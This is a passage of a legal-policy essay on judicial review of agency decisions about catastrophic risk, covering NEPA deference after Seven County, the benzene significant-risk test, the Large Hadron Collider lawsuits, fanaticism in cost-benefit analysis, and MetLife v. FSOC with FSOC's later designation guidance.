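Garcia also relied on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told lower courts to interfere less in NEPA cases. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the federal board that approved it for not fully studying the extra oil drilling and refining the railway might lead to. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh, who had sat on the 2016 nuclear panel as an appeals judge, wrote that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects it did not regulate.

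He also told courts to defer when an agency decides how far and how deeply to investigate, as long as its choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness." He added that a flawed statement need not invalidate a project unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision. That makes it harder for a challenger to win by showing that an agency overlooked an unlikely disaster.

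The test from the 2012 decision has survived so far. Garcia distinguished that decision instead of treating it as outdated, and he still required the NRC to consider every important aspect of the problem. He gave the agency more freedom in how it treated aging and storms because they were only inputs to its estimate of accidents. An agency that ignored accidents altogether could rely much less on *Seven County*.

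Kavanaugh based this deference on the fact that NEPA is purely procedural. An agency that imposes costs on an industry acts under another statute with its own requirements, and can't assume that a court will be as tolerant of gaps in its analysis. *Baltimore Gas* is more useful to such an agency because O'Connor applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which courts also use to review most rules.

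### Choices that reasons cannot settle

*Baltimore Gas* is also central to a broader argument for deference. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that it describes the Supreme Court's practice better than *State Farm*, decided in the same term. They counted 64 cases since then in which the Court ruled on a claim that an agency had acted arbitrarily, and agencies lost only five. They acknowledge that the cases reaching the Supreme Court may not be typical, and that agencies do somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit.

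Gersen and Vermeule start with an agency that must decide under deep uncertainty. Experts will supply probabilities if pressed, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is put. The agency can then prepare for the worst case, as under the maximin rule, hope for the best, or choose something in between, as Farber proposed. Gersen and Vermeule think all of these attitudes are equally rational, so the agency may have no "first-order" reason, meaning a reason to think one option better than another. It can still have a "second-order" reason to make some choice instead of none.

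Gersen and Vermeule give the example of the flat-tailed horned lizard. The law required the Interior Department to decide whether to list it as a threatened species, but the department had no reliable count of how many were left, so it couldn't show that the population was healthy or that it was in danger. A court that insisted on a first-order reason could strike down either decision, and the department would have to start again or make up a justification. Gersen and Vermeule conclude that the court should let the choice stand. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2015) says that even tossing a coin may be rational in such a case. He would still have courts check that the agency had made a reasonable effort to gather information, unless nobody could tell whether more research would help.

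If an optimistic assumption is always as good as a pessimistic one, an agency can ignore any catastrophe whose probability it can't estimate by assuming the best. The NRC came close to doing that at Diablo Canyon.

Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, offer a more general reply, although they do not discuss disasters. They argue that legal reasoning is still possible when probabilities are unavailable. Agencies often lack information because they designed or ran their monitoring badly, so a judge can ask why the agency knows so little and what it should do about that. A judge can also ask whether it considered all the available evidence and took competing views seriously. This reply works better for dangers that give early signs, because there is much more to monitor. Reactor operators, for example, learn from faulty parts and minor accidents, and the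 NRC drew on decades of plant studies for its 2024 estimates.

*Baltimore Gas* supports Gersen and Vermeule less than they claim. They treat the zero-release assumption as a permissible choice to be optimistic. But the NRC had first-order reasons for thinking the assumption would do no harm, because it had evidence about ground water and the table was cautious overall.

Their theory is more persuasive about what an agency decides than about what it may leave out of its study. In the 2006 and 2012 cases, the judges required the NRC to examine a bad outcome, but not to take a pessimistic view of it. A court could require an agency to describe the disaster and its consequences, then accept either a cautious or an optimistic decision about what to do. This would protect regulators equally, whether or not they wanted to prepare for the worst.

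Part of Gersen and Vermeule's theory no longer holds. They relied on *Chevron*, which has since been overruled, to let agencies decide which factors were relevant when a statute was unclear. Bolinder agrees with them that courts should defer heavily to an agency's policy judgment, but that deference does not extend to deciding which factors the statute makes relevant. If a statute makes the danger of a catastrophe relevant, an agency can't leave it out by calling it too uncertain to consider.

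The theory also assumes that the agency has to decide, as the Interior Department was legally required to do about the lizard. If no statute or deadline required a decision about the dam, its regulator could wait for better evidence, so the need to decide would be a weak reason for ordering the work. The same applies when an agency repeals a safety rule without being required to, as NHTSA did in *State Farm*.

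## When a probability is too small to count: benzene and the particle colliders

Judges in the nuclear cases let an agency disregard a harm that was "remote and speculative," but they never said how unlikely a harm had to be to qualify. Three Supreme Court justices had offered some figures in 1980, in a dispute over benzene, which causes leukemia. Decades later, two courts dismissed a claim that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, without weighing the probability against the size of the loss.

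### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene is a component of gasoline and a raw material for solvents and pesticides. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, limited it to 10 parts per million of air. Studies then linked it to leukemia, mostly at much higher exposures, and in 1978 OSHA lowered the limit to 1 part per million. OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million caused leukemia. Its policy for any carcinogen was to presume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

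In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality of four. The statute authorized standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment," and Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a "significant" risk before it could tighten the limit. Without that requirement, he thought, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit, since industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance.

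Stevens left it to OSHA to decide which risks were significant, but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapors had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well want to act. Stevens did not say where the line falls between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. Only Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined this part of his opinion.

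Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. That standard applies to the finding of significant risk, not to the harm itself, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death can meet it if the evidence for that figure is good enough. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or offer "anything approaching scientific certainty." It could also make cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported those assumptions.

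OSHA might have met this test with the industry's own evidence. One industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000 per worker, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is close to Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. But OSHA refused to rely on the calculation and offered no estimate of its own. It said it had to choose the most protective level because it could not quantify the benefits precisely. The plurality declined to make the missing finding itself. OSHA issued the 1 part per million limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

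Justice Powell would also have required OSHA to show that the costs bore a reasonable relationship to the benefits. The plurality left that question open. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits in the statute, so OSHA did not have to compare them. A finding of significant risk lets OSHA regulate, but it does not show that a rule is worth its cost.

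### One person's odds and one disaster's odds

Stevens's figures are odds for one exposed person, which suited a statute meant to protect each employee and a hazard that harms people separately. If 30,000 workers each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, about 30 will die. But when a disaster would kill many people at once, each person's odds can be tiny even if the expected number of deaths is large. The table compares the industry's estimate for benzene with a hypothetical disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 10 million Americans.

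| | Benzene (30,000 workers) | Disaster (340 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| One person's yearly risk | at most 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 34 million |
| Expected deaths per year | at most 0.33 | 10 |

The disaster poses nearly 400 times less risk to any one person than benzene does, but its expected death toll is 30 times higher. A court that applied Stevens's examples directly to a disaster could therefore dismiss a greater danger than the one OSHA was trying to control. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the event's probability, and even a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to about eight expected deaths.

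### The lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border where physicists collide beams of particles. CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, built it with some American help. In March 2008, months before it started up, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They claimed that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet," a clump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, could set off a runaway reaction.

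The government defended the collider's safety with *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report by CERN's safety group (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). The group argued mainly from cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Earth for billions of years. Some of them collide with more energy than the machine can produce, yet the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars have survived. The group also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate before it reached the walls of the detector. Measurements at an earlier collider had made strangelets look even less likely.

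In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Gillmor dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the physics. The plaintiffs relied on NEPA, the law behind most of the nuclear cases, which requires an impact statement only for "major Federal actions." The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and had no vote on CERN's council. That was too little money and control to make the collider a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction. Gillmor acknowledged that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but she thought it belonged in the political process.

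The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a short ruling that does not serve as precedent. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the suit, because he had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm" rather than a credible threat. Even if the collider destroyed the Earth, the missing impact statement would not have been the cause, because CERN alone ran the machine. A ruling in Wagner's favor also would not have stopped CERN, which he had never properly served with the lawsuit.

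Most of this reasoning would also apply to a machine with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the Earth, since the American share of the budget and CERN's control would be the same. Only the remark about speculative fear concerns probability, and the court did not say how likely a harm must be to count as credible, or whether that depends on how severe the harm would be. Sixteen years later, the D.C. Circuit let people living near reactors sue over a very small risk of an accident, but it had a long history of reactor studies to draw on.

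### How a judge could assess the danger

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered how a judge might handle a suit like Sancho's that got past these obstacles. A court can halt an activity until trial if the case raises "serious questions" and the plaintiff would suffer much more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. Losing the Earth is worse than delaying an experiment, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions were serious. A judge cannot check the physics, and the specialists who can mostly depend on the field for their careers.

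Johnson therefore suggests that the judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion. In his latest version, Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, lists five things to look for:

- theory that may turn out to be wrong,
- mistakes in calculations, data or assumptions,
- credulity and neglect, including groupthink,
- conflicts of interest, and
- fraud.

A judge would have plenty to examine in the collider's safety case. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that this one might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's next report, in 2003, relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, but one of the theory's pioneers questioned it a year later. CERN then commissioned a new analysis based partly on eight white dwarfs, very dense old stars that would have trapped dangerous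 black holes and been destroyed by them. Data on five of the eight came from a single paper. CERN employed one of the analysis's two authors and had approved the other for a visiting position.

A very small probability also takes no account of the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Johnson borrows this point from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg:

chance of disaster = (chance argument is sound × chance of disaster if sound) + (chance argument is flawed × chance of disaster if flawed)

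In a talk, one of the white dwarf paper's authors put a key probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ (a one followed by 40 zeros). Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the collider has a 1 in a million chance of destroying the Earth. The total risk is then about 1 in a billion, and the 1 in 10⁴⁰ figure hardly affects it.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, cites a finding that about one in ten articles in two leading journals contained statistical errors. But as Johnson acknowledges, a mistake in the safety argument would not make the collider dangerous. The judge also needs to know how likely a disaster would be if the argument were wrong, and no journal's error rate can show that. The formula therefore gives the judge good reason to distrust the figure of 1 in 10⁴⁰ but does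 not provide a better estimate.

Under Johnson's method, judges decide whom to trust, which they are good at. But the method would also cast doubt on almost any advanced experiment, because the people who understand one are usually involved in it. Johnson was undecided about whether a court should stop the collider. His findings seem a better reason for ordering an independent review than for shutting down the collider. The cosmic-ray argument also deserves some credit by his own standard, because it is simple and he thinks simple arguments leave less room for bias.

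Judges can use ordinary risk figures when the danger is familiar enough. Johnson cites a 1997 case in which a federal court in Hawaii relied on costs and probabilities when it refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. Engineers can use past launches to estimate how often rockets fail, but they have no such record for black holes made in a laboratory.

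### When the loss overwhelms the probability

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, tried a cost-benefit analysis of an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion by valuing each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total to allow for future generations. He then assumed that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of creating a strangelet that destroyed the Earth:

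$600 trillion × 1/10,000,000 = $60 million a year

Posner found that the collider would leave society $100 million worse off over ten years, after discounting and with a generous guess at the value of the research. Johnson made slightly different guesses about the value of the research and of a life, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agrees that these dangers deserve more attention but thinks Posner developed his method thinly and applied it unevenly.

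The probability was no more certain. Parson reports that a team at CERN put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, while Brookhaven, the laboratory that ran the collider, gave limits from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on its assumptions. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower or zero. But the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that even a low limit may not be reassuring. Over ten years, the CERN team's limit is 1 in 50 million, which still allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion.

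Posner valued each life at $50,000 because he thought people would pay disproportionately little to avoid extremely small risks. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. Using $5 million a life, he values the loss of everyone alive at the time at $30 quadrillion. If he also counts every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the loss reaches $3.87 septillion, or nearly $4 trillion times a trillion. At that value, avoiding even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of extinction is worth $3.9 billion, more than twice what Posner thought it cost to build and run the collider.

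If a loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero will make it outweigh everything else in the calculation, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of an official choosing between an air pollution program that will probably save a few thousand lives and research with a tiny chance of preventing extinction. If the official places a high enough value on human survival, the research always has the higher expected value.

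Pascal's mugging is an extreme version of the same problem. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause some immense harm by magic if you refuse. You doubt him, but he can always threaten a harm large enough to make up for your doubt. In regulation, suggesting that an activity might cause extinction would be enough to stop it. The activity's supporters could use the same argument. Stephen Hawking called the Large Hadron Collider "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out." If that has even a tiny chance of being true, the calculation could require CERN to run the collider.

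### Ways to resist fanaticism

An agency could cap the loss it counts for any outcome. If the cap were Posner's $600 trillion, avoiding a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of extinction would be worth 60 cents instead of $3.9 billion. Phillips-Robins thinks some cap is reasonable because people accept small risks of death in exchange for other things they value. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap, as it does when economists cap the worst loss to escape the dismal theorem.

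He also suggests treating extraordinary estimates with more suspicion. An analyst starts with a prior, meaning a general expectation about what programs of this kind achieve, and gives a new estimate less weight the less reliable it is. Suppose experience suggests that programs' effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, and that the typical error in an estimate is as large as the estimate itself. The adjusted figure is then:

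adjusted estimate = claim × 1,000² ÷ (1,000² + claim²)

| Lives a program claims to save | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

Beyond 1,000 lives, a bigger claim counts for less, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. This reply is the most convincing because it explains why such threats deserve little weight. But the result depends on the bell curve. If the true effects have a fat tail, as losses from pandemics and earthquakes do, the analyst should discount large claims much less. A prior based on ordinary programs could also lead an agency to dismiss a real danger because it had never seen one like it.

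The simplest reply is to ignore any probability below a fixed cut-off, such as one in a million. Phillips-Robins describes a sequence of choices that makes any cut-off look arbitrary. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. Reducing that chance very slightly to save vastly more lives seems better still, and so does the next such trade. After enough steps, the probability is tiny. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step made things worse, and a cut-off implies that one minute reduction turns an excellent option into a worthless one. The argument matters less to an agency that counts only people alive today. If each step multiplies the lives saved by ten, the number exceeds the world's population while the chance of success is still above 99.99 percent.

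Cut-offs also cause practical problems. An agency can bring a risk below a cut-off by dividing it into smaller parts. In the earlier example of spent-fuel fires, the risk was one in a million per site per year, but 3 in 1,000 for 50 sites over 60 years. The right cut-off also depends on the size of the loss. Phillips-Robins suggests that a 0.01 percent risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001 percent risk of a dangerous new germ escaping is not. To set each cut-off sensibly, an agency has to weigh probability against loss, which is most of a cost-benefit analysis.

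A cut-off also treats well-supported and poorly supported probabilities alike. Parson reports that an asteroid large enough to kill most or all people strikes about once every 50 to 100 million years. A one-in-a-million cut-off would exclude that risk, although it amounts to roughly 80 to 160 expected deaths a year at today's population. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk from past impacts and by tracking objects in space, but nobody has observed a stable strangelet. Stevens's requirement of reputable scientific support would help a court distinguish the two risks.

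## MetLife v. FSOC: assuming the disaster without estimating its likelihood

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of US financial regulators, assumed that the insurer MetLife was already in serious trouble and described how the damage might spread, but declined to say how likely the trouble was. The NRC made the opposite omission when it studied fires in spent-fuel pools, estimating their likelihood but neglecting their consequences. In 2016 a federal judge overturned FSOC's decision on MetLife, mainly because FSOC had not followed its own guidance and partly because it had ignored cost.

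### The vote on MetLife

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Senate Banking Committee believed that AIG, a giant insurer at the center of the crisis, had escaped meaningful federal oversight. Congress therefore let FSOC "designate" financial companies that are not banks. The Federal Reserve supervises designated companies and must set stricter rules for them on matters such as capital and ready cash. FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal regulators, and an insurance expert appointed by the President. A designation needs two-thirds of the votes, including the Secretary's.

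FSOC may designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States." It must consider ten factors, such as the company's debts and its dealings with other large firms, along with "any other risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. It may also designate a company whose size or activities pose a threat even without distress, but it did not use that test for MetLife.

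MetLife was the country's largest publicly traded insurer, with more than $900 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve supervised it until 2013, when MetLife sold its bank. FSOC then studied the company for 17 months and voted 9 to 1 in December 2014 to designate it. The insurance expert dissented because he disagreed with some of FSOC's findings about the effects of distress at MetLife and how well state insurance regulators could respond.

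FSOC explained its decision in 341 pages. *Brief for Appellant* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), the Justice Department's later defense of the designation, describes two ways FSOC thought trouble at MetLife could spread. One was that firms that had lent to MetLife or invested in it might lose money. FSOC put these capital-market exposures at $183 billion and calculated that a default on one type of MetLife debt could push as many as 65 money market funds below their promised value of one dollar a share. In 2008, a single fund's fall below a dollar had set off a run on the others.

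MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly. In one program it lent out bonds in return for about $30 billion in cash, which it put into riskier, longer-term investments. If the borrowers returned the bonds and asked for their cash, MetLife would have to sell those investments at whatever price it could get, which would lower the value of other firms' similar investments. Policyholders could add to the pressure by cashing in their policies, $50 billion of which they could withdraw with little or no penalty.

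### A change of policy that FSOC denied

MetLife sued in Washington. Judge Rosemary Collyer first rejected the company's argument that its foreign business made it ineligible for designation. But in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation on three grounds, two of which concerned guidance FSOC had published in 2012.

In that guidance, FSOC had sorted the ten statutory factors into six categories. It wrote that three of them (a company's size, its links with other firms, and the lack of substitutes for its services) would help assess the impact of the company's distress on the economy. The other three (heavy borrowing, reliance on short-term funding, and the strength of existing regulation) would help "assess the vulnerability" of the company to distress. When FSOC designated MetLife, however, it treated all six as ways to assess the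 effects of distress and denied that it had ever promised to evaluate how likely distress was.

Collyer applied a rule from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to start treating a single swear word on television as indecent. Under that rule, an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy. It owes a more detailed explanation if people have relied heavily on the old policy, or if the new one rests on findings of fact that contradict those behind the old one.

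If the dam regulator from earlier sections had promised to assess each dam's chance of collapse before ordering any work, it could withdraw that promise under *Fox Television* by explaining that such estimates had proved unreliable, but it could not order the work without an estimate and deny having made the promise.

FSOC took roughly that second course. Its lawyer told Collyer that its position had been "consistent all the way along." He added, for the first time at oral argument, that if FSOC had changed its policy, it had explained the change by saying that a likelihood test would set "an unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Collyer answered that this argument came too late. The argument was also weak because FSOC denied changing its policy and had written those words to explain what the statute required, not why it was departing from its guidance.

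### Exposures are not losses

FSOC had also written in 2012 that a threat to financial stability meant damage to the financial system "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy." Collyer found that FSOC had never shown damage on that scale. FSOC added up other firms' exposure to MetLife and repeatedly said that they "could sustain losses," but it did not estimate the losses, identify which firms would have to react, or explain how their reactions would destabilize the markets.

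FSOC measured lenders' exposure to MetLife without subtracting collateral. Suppose a bank has lent MetLife $100 million against bonds of the same value. If MetLife fails, the bank keeps the bonds and might sell them for $97 million. It would lose $3 million, but FSOC's method would record an exposure of $100 million. MetLife had asked FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral. FSOC refused because lenders who seize collateral may sell it quickly, which lowers prices for everyone else. That danger is real, but it should be counted with the damage from hurried sales, and Collyer noted that FSOC had not quantified it there either.

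"Predictive judgment must be based on reasoned predictions," she wrote, and "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." FSOC could have answered this criticism without knowing how likely MetLife was to fail, by assuming the failure and estimating the losses under several scenarios, much as the Ninth Circuit had wanted the NRC to do for an attack on Diablo Canyon. Regulators already ask large banks to estimate their losses in an imagined recession.

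Collyer was somewhat too harsh in describing FSOC's work as just addition. The figure of 65 money market funds is a projection of a specific consequence, and FSOC had the 2008 run as evidence of what might come next. But FSOC reached its conclusion about the whole economy mostly by adding up things that could go wrong.

### The cost to MetLife

MetLife claimed that designation would cost it billions of dollars. FSOC declined to consider that cost because Dodd-Frank did not require a cost-benefit analysis. By the time Collyer ruled, the Supreme Court had held in *Michigan v. EPA* that EPA could not ignore cost in deciding whether regulation was "appropriate."

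The same word appears in Dodd-Frank, but only in the phrase about "risk-related factors," so Collyer had to explain how a company's costs relate to risk. She relied partly on FSOC's guidance. She reasoned that if some of the factors measure a company's vulnerability, then "risk" must include the risk that the company gets into trouble, and billions of dollars in new costs might weaken MetLife. FSOC had not answered that argument. She concluded that unless FSOC considered cost, nobody could know whether the designation "does significantly more harm than good."

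This is the weakest of her three grounds. A rule that makes an insurer hold more capital may reduce its profits, but it also helps the insurer absorb losses. The cost of such a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company will become more fragile. Costs that add no safety, such as unnecessary paperwork, would support her reasoning better, but she did not distinguish them from the cost of holding more capital.

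Unlike EPA in 2012, FSOC could not say what its decision would require of the company, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for designated insurers. FSOC argued that considering cost should wait until those standards existed. But when it made its decision, FSOC had called cost irrelevant and had not said that anyone would consider it later. Collyer therefore rejected the argument, as the Supreme Court had rejected a similar one in *Michigan*. FSOC could have avoided the problem by estimating costs under a few possible sets of standards.

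### FSOC's defense

The government appealed, and Mizer and colleagues argued that Congress had asked what would happen if a company got into trouble, not how likely that was. The words "material financial distress at" the company "could pose a threat" assume the distress. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress told FSOC to arrange supervision for companies that may pose risks "in the event of their material financial distress or failure." None of the ten factors mentions the likelihood of failure.

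Congress wrote the law this way because AIG had looked safe before it collapsed. Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that AIG had failed to protect itself against "a very unlikely event," a severe fall in both housing and the economy. If FSOC had to show that a company was likely to fail, it would miss firms like AIG and identify mainly those already in visible trouble, when stricter rules might come too late. Alan Greenspan, a former chairman, told Congress that a crisis has to be unanticipated because "if it is anticipated, it will be arbitraged away," meaning that traders would act on the forecast and change the outcome.

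Greenspan's argument is stronger against predicting the date of a crisis than against estimating how often crises occur. Insurers can price fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn down. But large financial companies fail rarely and for different reasons, so FSOC could estimate only a wide range of probabilities from past failures.

Mizer and colleagues also disputed Collyer's reading of the guidance. They argued that a company's vulnerability differs from its likelihood of distress. Heavy borrowing matters even if nobody can say when a crisis will come, because a heavily indebted company uses up its capital sooner and has to sell more assets. FSOC had examined all three vulnerability categories in detail and found that MetLife had higher total leverage (debts relative to its own funds) than all but one of its peers. When FSOC meant to promise a particular study in the guidance,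 such as one of how easily regulators could wind a company up, it said so plainly. FSOC had also designated AIG, Prudential and GE Capital in 2013 without assessing their likelihood of distress. MetLife knew about those decisions, which weakens its claim to have relied on a different reading.

Collyer put too much weight on one sentence of the guidance, in which FSOC wrote that heavily indebted companies "are more likely to be more vulnerable." She read this as a commitment to evaluate the likelihood of distress, but it only describes which companies are vulnerable. Other parts of the guidance support her better. FSOC had said its initial screening measured both a company's susceptibility to distress and the potential for that distress to spread, and it had merged these two separate inquiries. Still, it could probably have kept its promise without calculating a probability, by using the evidence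 it already had to explain whether MetLife was more or less fragile than similar companies.

On cost, the government argued that Congress had already decided to supervise companies more strictly if their distress could threaten the financial system, so FSOC had no authority to reconsider whether that supervision was worthwhile. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about cotton dust in 1981. The government also stressed that Congress had limited the additional factors to "risk-related" ones and had let FSOC choose them.

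In the district court, groups of economists, insurance scholars, and law and finance professors filed briefs supporting FSOC. The law and finance group included Adrian Vermeule, who advocates judicial deference under deep uncertainty. Another group of academics supported MetLife, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the national association of state insurance regulators.

### How far the ruling reaches

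The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal in October 2016 but never decided it. After President Trump took office, the government and MetLife agreed to end the case, and the court dismissed the appeal in January 2018, leaving MetLife free of the designation. FSOC had already removed the designations of AIG and GE Capital, and it removed Prudential's later that year.

Collyer's decision therefore remains a ruling by one trial judge. It settled the dispute between MetLife and FSOC, but it doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, and didn't bind Collyer herself in other cases. A later court may still find her reasons persuasive. An appeals court's decision would have bound every federal trial judge in Washington, where companies bring many of their challenges to federal agencies.

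Collyer based the duty to assess a company's vulnerability entirely on FSOC's guidance. She did not hold that Dodd-Frank required it, or that arbitrary-and-capricious review requires every agency to estimate the probability of a disaster. Under this part of the ruling, an agency that had not committed to such an assessment could assume a disaster and study its consequences. The *Fox Television* rule, however, binds every agency, because the Supreme Court established it and Collyer only applied it.

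The ruling on losses also rested formally on FSOC's guidance, which had defined a threat by the severity of the damage. But a judge could reach the same result under *State Farm*, because an agency that justifies a rule by the size of a disaster needs evidence connecting the failure it fears to the damage it predicts. Any agency that treats this part of the opinion as a technicality about FSOC's wording would be taking a risk.

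Collyer went furthest on cost, suggesting in a footnote that *Michigan* might have superseded several D.C. Circuit decisions under which agencies need not do a cost-benefit analysis unless Congress tells them to. But *Michigan* did not require a formal analysis, and Collyer's reasoning depended on the word "appropriate" and on FSOC's account of vulnerability. An agency under a different statute could distinguish her ruling fairly easily.

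The government's defense relied partly on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled, so a judge would now decide independently whether "could pose a threat" assumes distress. FSOC might win without deference because it has a good argument from the text alone. The phrase "that the Council deems appropriate" may also help, because it expressly gives FSOC discretion.

### The guidance since 2016

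FSOC has changed its position on likelihood and cost with each change of administration since the ruling. A March 30, 2026 proposal sets out this history (Federal Register, 2026).

| Guidance | Assess likelihood of distress? | Weigh costs and benefits? | Damage that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Disputed in *MetLife* | No | "Significant" damage to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | "Severe" damage to the economy |
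| 2023 | No | No | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | "Severe" damage to the economy |

In 2019 FSOC also decided to deal first with risky activities across the market, and to designate individual companies only if that failed. It dropped this order of priority in 2023 so it could respond to threats wherever they arose. The 2026 proposal would restore it and give a company or its regulators a chance to fix a problem before designation, generally within 180 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs FSOC, said in U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* that FSOC should focus on risks across markets "rather than single out individual firms." FSOC voted unanimously to propose the guidance.

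Under the proposal, FSOC would estimate the likelihood of distress when it assessed the benefits of designation. It could use market prices, a company's accounts, or the history of similar companies that failed, and it would give a number where possible. It would not have to find that distress was "reasonably likely," because financial failures are hard to predict. A low probability would count against designation, but FSOC could still designate a company if the potential harm was large enough, which answers much of the objection about AIG.

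Suppose supervision would cost $500 million a year, and the company's collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion. Supervision breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of collapse by 1 in 2,000. If a severe financial crisis happens about once every 30 years, and the company would have a 1 in 20 chance of collapsing in one, its yearly chance of collapse is about 1 in 600. Supervision would then have to remove 30 percent of that risk to break even.

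FSOC would need to be careful with the second of those probabilities. It proposes to assess a company's likelihood of distress assuming general financial stress and a weak economy, which is sensible because a collapse does the most damage in bad times. But this gives the company's chance of failing in a crisis, the 1 in 20 in the example. If FSOC treated it as a yearly chance, supervision would seem to break even by removing only 1 percent of the risk.

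Critics think the new requirements would protect companies more than the public. In *Comment to FSOC*, the consumer group Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club argue that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. FSOC acknowledges that the extra steps could delay action on risks that designation would have handled better. Its analysis of the proposal gives no dollar estimate of the benefits, which it says are hard to quantify because they depend on "low-frequency tail events" and on how people respond, but it still concludes that the benefits would justify the costs. A company facing designation or an advocate of stricter rules could fairly ask why FSOC should not be equally free to rely on a qualitative judgment when it decides to regulate.

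The proposal was not final by autumn 2026. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) records that FSOC reviewed the public comments on July 15 and was still working on a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of FSOC's September 29 meeting, mentions votes on a budget and minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 version applies until FSOC adopts a replacement.

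If FSOC adopts the proposal, it will again be making commitments that a designated company can cite in court. FSOC describes the new guidance as nonbinding. It also wrote in 2012 that its guidance imposed no duties on anyone, but Collyer held that FSOC still had to explain a change. A future FSOC that wanted to designate a company without estimating the company's likelihood of distress would have to acknowledge the departure and give its reasons, or withdraw the guidance first.

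## When courts check the arithmetic: pipelines, securities and carbon

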